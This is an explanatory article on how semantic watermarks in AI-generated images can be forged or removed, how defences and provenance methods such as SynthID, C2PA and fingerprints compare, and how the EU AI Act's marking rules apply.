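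An attacker might also search for a different picture that produces an acceptable code. Feng and colleagues do not establish how difficult this search would be. Their check tries 2,389 of the 16.8 million possible codes, so if codes were evenly spread, about one unrelated picture in 7,000 would qualify. The forger would still have to transfer the ring to that picture, and would need access to the provider's check to know when a picture qualified. A public checking service would therefore make the search much easier.

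IRIS takes 1.87 seconds to produce a picture, compared with 1.30 for Tree-Ring, and the provider needs to store only the key. IRIS detected 96 percent of marked pictures after JPEG compression at quality 30, but larger changes in brightness or heavier blurring alter the code and cause it to miss marked pictures. The mark carries no message, so it cannot identify a user.

Other recent schemes have different requirements, according to Feng and colleagues. SLICE, like SEAL and SemBind, needs an extra generated picture. SafeTR and Dual-Guard need a stored record for each image, while MetaSeal embeds a cryptographic signature in the finished picture. *CSGuard* (2026) ties generation and inversion to a secret matrix, so an outsider can't invert a picture the way the provider does. This reduced the forgery success rate from 100 to 28 percent, but the scheme remains vulnerable to an attacker who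 has the provider's exact model.

### Comparing the recovered noise with the original

Lee and colleagues base a test on the unavoidable error and run it before the watermark check. One version measures the angle between the original and recovered noise. Another divides the noise into a grid, compares how values vary together in each patch, and averages the five largest discrepancies. Both can work with existing watermarks because they don't change how the provider generates images.

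The results are AUC scores, which here give the probability that a genuine picture looks closer to its original noise than a forgery does. For reprompted forgeries made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the angle test reached an AUC of 1.000 on SDXL, PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1 with all six watermarks tested. When the attacker had the provider's own model, its AUC ranged from 0.955 to 0.983 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.919 to 0.981 on Stable Diffusion 3. The patch test's AUC fell as low as 0.804 on Stable Diffusion 3.

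A check with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the strict settings a provider needs. Suppose the scores of genuine and forged pictures follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.98. A check that wrongly rejects one genuine picture in a thousand would then catch only about 43 percent of forgeries. Lee and colleagues give only AUC in their main tables, but they plot curves for low error rates for the patch test on SDXL with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy. They also found that some kinds of added noise spread out the scores of genuine pictures, which could bring back the overlap between genuine and forged scores that makes stricter thresholds ineffective.

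The larger practical problem is keeping the original noise. Lee and colleagues assume that a big provider cannot store the features of every picture, but their test also assumes that the original noise is available. The watermark key alone cannot recreate it, because Tree-Ring fixes only the rings and Gaussian Shading fixes only the signs. The provider would have to save the noise or the random seed that produced it. At two bytes per number, the noise for ten million Stable Diffusion pictures would fill about 330 gigabytes, which is affordable. With Gaussian Shading, the message and nonce would identify the right entry. Finding it is harder with Tree-Ring, because many pictures can share one key.

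Lee and colleagues discuss an attacker who first removes an image's watermark and then adds a new one. They argue that this would damage the image and distort the noise further, but they did not test the attack because of the resources it requires and the poor image quality.

### Defences against removal

SemBind and the geometric test address only forgery, not removal. SemBind may leave Imprint-Removal as effective as before, because the picture stays recognisable. The provider would therefore compute roughly the right code and still recover a reversed message. The geometric test can reject a picture whose noise has drifted, but this doesn't help against removal because a picture without its mark already fails the watermark check.

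There is some evidence that IRIS resists removal. Regeneration removed 3 percent of its marks, and an attack that made small, calculated pixel changes removed 9 percent, even though Feng and colleagues gave that attacker the unmarked version of the picture as a target. However, IRIS has not yet been tested against Imprint-Removal, which can erase Gaussian Shading marks even though the same two attacks removed none of them in Feng and colleagues' tests.

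## What a detected or missing watermark proves about an image's origin

A provider that detects its watermark in a picture may conclude that the picture is AI-generated, that its own generator made it, and that a particular user requested it. All three conclusions are wrong in Müller and colleagues' moon-landing example, where a watermark copied from Alice's generated image of a diving cat leads the provider to trace a real photograph to her.

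A picture forged by reprompting really is AI-generated, but the attacker's model made it and Alice had no part in it. A platform that only labels AI images would label it correctly, but a provider that closed Alice's account over it would punish the wrong person.

The attacks of Müller et al. can forge a watermark using any marked image, including one that someone else has posted online. If the watermark identifies users, the forgery could then be traced to the innocent person who generated that image. In an earlier attack on Tree-Ring, by Saberi and colleagues, the forger had to request a special marked image from the provider, so if the watermark had identified users, every forgery would have led back to the forger's own account.

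Even a genuine mark doesn't show that Alice is responsible for everything in the picture. Because these marks survive ordinary editing, someone could add an offensive slogan to her cat picture and the check would probably still return her name.

### How much a match is worth

Forgery could raise the false positive rate well above Gaussian Shading's nominal one in a million. As an illustration, suppose a provider checks a million pictures that it did not make, one in 10,000 is an attempted forgery, and 95 percent of attempts succeed, as they did with Imprint-Forgery on FLUX.1. The provider would then wrongly identify about 95 forged pictures as its own, compared with about one picture by chance at the nominal rate.

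accepted forgeries = 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.95 = 95

accidental matches = 999,900 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1

The provider wrongly accepts about 96 pictures, compared with one at the nominal rate. Only the 95 percent figure comes from an experiment. The share of attempted forgeries is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

That share would be higher among disputed pictures. People usually ask where a picture came from when it could embarrass or incriminate someone, or when someone would benefit from having it dismissed as fake. Forgers have reason to choose the same pictures, and little reason to forge a mark on an ordinary holiday photograph.

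An investigator can express the strength of a match as a ratio:

strength = P(match if the provider made the picture) / P(match if it did not)

This calculation assumes that the check finds nearly every genuine mark. Without forgers, a match would make the odds that the provider made the picture a million times higher. With one attempted forgery per 10,000 pictures from other sources, that factor drops to about 10,400. If one in ten disputed pictures from other sources is an attempted forgery, it drops to about 10.5. An investigator who started with even odds would then have a 9 percent chance of being wrong if they attributed a matching picture to the provider. Lowering the rate of accidental matches would barely help, because nearly all the errors come from forgeries.

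### When the check finds nothing

A missing watermark is weak evidence that an image is real, because a provider may fail to recognise its own image after an Imprint-Removal attack. If attackers had removed the watermark from half of the provider's disputed images, a missing watermark would only double the odds that an image came from somewhere else.

An image without a provider's watermark may still have come from another image generator. A provider's check detects only its own mark, and someone who runs an open model at home can leave out the watermarking step. Forensic tools instead look for traces that generators leave unintentionally. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) makes these tools optional because its drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements.

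### Google's SynthID

Müller and colleagues added Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading watermarks to open models themselves and did not test any company's deployed watermark. Their attack success rates therefore apply to those two schemes as they installed them. They name Google among the companies that use watermarks or have promised to, but Google's image watermark works differently from both.

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe a watermark that Google adds after the picture is finished. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with it. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to the pixels, and another, the decoder, looks for them. The developers train the two together to solve roughly this problem:

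minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The picture is x, f adds the mark, and τ applies a random edit such as compression. The detector g outputs +1 if it detects the mark and −1 if it doesn't, and the penalty ℓ grows when g is wrong. The distance d measures how visible the mark is, and ε is the upper limit on d. A separate part of the system recovers a message, which can distinguish between generators or customers. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

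Google chose this design partly because a single watermark can cover all its current and future generators, and partly for speed. Google expects to check images far more often than it generates them, and inverting a diffusion model for every check would take a lot of computation.

SynthID does not store its mark in the initial noise, so the attacks on semantic watermarks don't show whether an outsider could forge it. Gowal and colleagues treat forgery and removal as an attacker's two main goals. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make the important attacks difficult and expensive. To hinder copying, they train the encoder to produce a mark that depends on the picture, so a mark copied from one picture should fail on another. Google can also limit how many queries an outsider sends to the detector. Their main experiments measure picture quality and robustness to ordinary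 edits, not how often a forgery would pass.

Gowal and colleagues also distrust very low false positive rates that rest on formulas, as Gaussian Shading's does. They compare a picture's detection score with the scores of n unmarked pictures that they have set aside:

p = (1 + number of those pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With a sample of n unmarked pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of one in a million requires about a million pictures. Even then, the false-positive guarantee covers pictures similar to those in the sample, not a picture that an attacker has altered to score highly.

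### Signed metadata and provider records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata, which is information stored in an image file alongside the pixels. The provider signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can verify who signed it and whether the signed content has changed. An attacker can't move the signature from Alice's cat picture to the moon landing picture, because the signature wouldn't match the new image. Adding a slogan to the cat picture would also invalidate the signature.

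Signed metadata is much harder to forge than a semantic watermark, but easy to lose. Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it on purpose. A missing signature therefore reveals little about an image's origin. A valid signature is only as trustworthy as the signer and the security of the key. Protecting the key is a particular problem when the generator runs on a user's own computer, and the Code of Practice makes an exception when the provider cannot protect it there.

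A provider can also store a fingerprint of each picture it generates, which is a short list of numbers computed from the picture. To check a picture, the provider computes a new fingerprint and searches for a similar one among those it stored. Gowal and colleagues explored this method and suggest requiring both the right watermark and a matching fingerprint to counter forgery. The moon landing photo would fail this test, since the provider never generated anything like it.

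The table shows what each kind of evidence would reveal in two cases, assuming that the attacks work.

| Evidence | Moon landing with Alice's mark | Alice's cat with its mark removed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic watermark | Detected and traced to Alice | Not detected |
| Signed metadata | No valid signature from the provider | Usually missing or no longer valid |
| Provider's fingerprint records | No match | Match, if the provider kept the record and the picture still looks similar |

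Fingerprints can thus help against removal as well as forgery. However, false matches become more common as the database grows, and storing fingerprints costs money, so Gowal and colleagues expect providers to keep them only for a limited time. After that, a missing record no longer suggests forgery. Fingerprints also offer little protection to Alice if someone adds a slogan to her cat picture, because the edited version may still match. To detect the edit, the provider would need to compare the picture with the original itself.

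### The EU's marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that synthetic images, audio, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

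The amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, reports that the regulation's only change to the Article 50 timetable was to give generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. That extension has ended, but providers don't have to go back and mark content generated before 2 August. Many AI images will therefore remain unmarked even if every provider obeys the law.

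The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the duty. They define robustness as the ability to tell a provider's AI content from other content despite common alterations and adversarial attacks. This definition covers forgery as well as removal, though it names neither, because a forged mark can cause a real photograph to be mistaken for the provider's AI content. Breaching the duty can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

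The Code of Practice is more explicit. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate for showing compliance. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must test their marks against copying, removal, regeneration and modification, and measure whether their checks can detect marks altered to misrepresent an image's origin. Imprint-Forgery and Reprompting would be obvious tests for a provider with a semantic watermark.

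The Code does not set a maximum success rate for such attacks. Signatories decide which threats are plausible and, until recognised benchmarks exist, may rely on their own tests and industry best practice. A provider could therefore follow the Code without showing that forgery is rare enough for its watermark to support an accusation.

For most images, the Code requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because its drafters found that no single technique meets all four legal requirements. Fingerprinting and logging are optional and are not enough on their own.

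Signatories must also make detection available for free, including to the general public where the public may see the images. This helps journalists and investigators, but a forger could use the same service to check whether an attack has succeeded. The Code encourages limits on the number of queries, which would slow down a forger who needs many attempts but do little against one whose first attempt is likely to pass.

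According to the European Commission, the legal duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. A provider that gives each user a separate Gaussian Shading message therefore can't rely on Article 50(2) and would need another legal basis. When the watermark is used this way, a forgery can directly harm an innocent person.

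### A new design or more evidence

Müller and colleagues conclude that semantic watermarks need fundamental improvements before they can resist forgery. A June 2025 AlphaGalileo press release, *Semantic watermarks for AI image recognition can be easily manipulated*, went further, reporting that no effective defences existed and that the researchers wanted a fundamental rethink of the approach. Müller warned that the findings "[call] into question how we can securely label and authenticate AI-generated content".

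The statement about defences is now out of date for forgery, since SemBind and the geometric test have reduced forgery in experiments. It remains closer to the truth for removal. Ruhr University Bochum's notice, *Paper accepted at CVPR'2025!*, described the changes to attacked images as unnoticeable to humans. That claim was always too strong, because faces and lettering can change visibly.

Gowal and colleagues accept that any watermark will sometimes fail and expect providers to use it alongside C2PA metadata and possibly fingerprints. This approach is compatible with redesigning semantic watermarks. Better designs would make each match stronger evidence of an image's origin, and in the meantime other evidence can limit the harm from a forged match.

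Adding evidence helps only if the provider combines it in a way that suits the decision. A platform that wants to label as many AI images as possible could label any image that has at least one of a watermark, a valid signature or a fingerprint match. An attacker who removed the watermark would still have to defeat the other checks, but a forged watermark alone would be enough to get a real photograph labelled as AI-generated. The platform could reduce the harm by stating which evidence the label is based on. The Code already requires detection results to indicate, where feasible, whether they come from metadata, a watermark or another technique.

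Before suspending a user, a provider should require both the watermark and a matching record. In the illustrative example, suppose one forged picture in 1,000 happened to resemble something in the accused user's records. Of the 95 forgeries that passed the watermark check, only about 0.1 on average would pass both checks. That figure would be higher if forgers chose pictures similar to the accused user's. The stricter rule would miss genuine cases in which the record had expired.

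A watermark match gives an investigator reason to ask the provider for the stored record and the user for the original file. A watermark on the moon landing photograph is easy to recognize as forged because printed copies existed decades before image generators. For a picture of yesterday's protest, the investigator would need to look for other photographs of the scene, witnesses, or an earlier copy without the mark.
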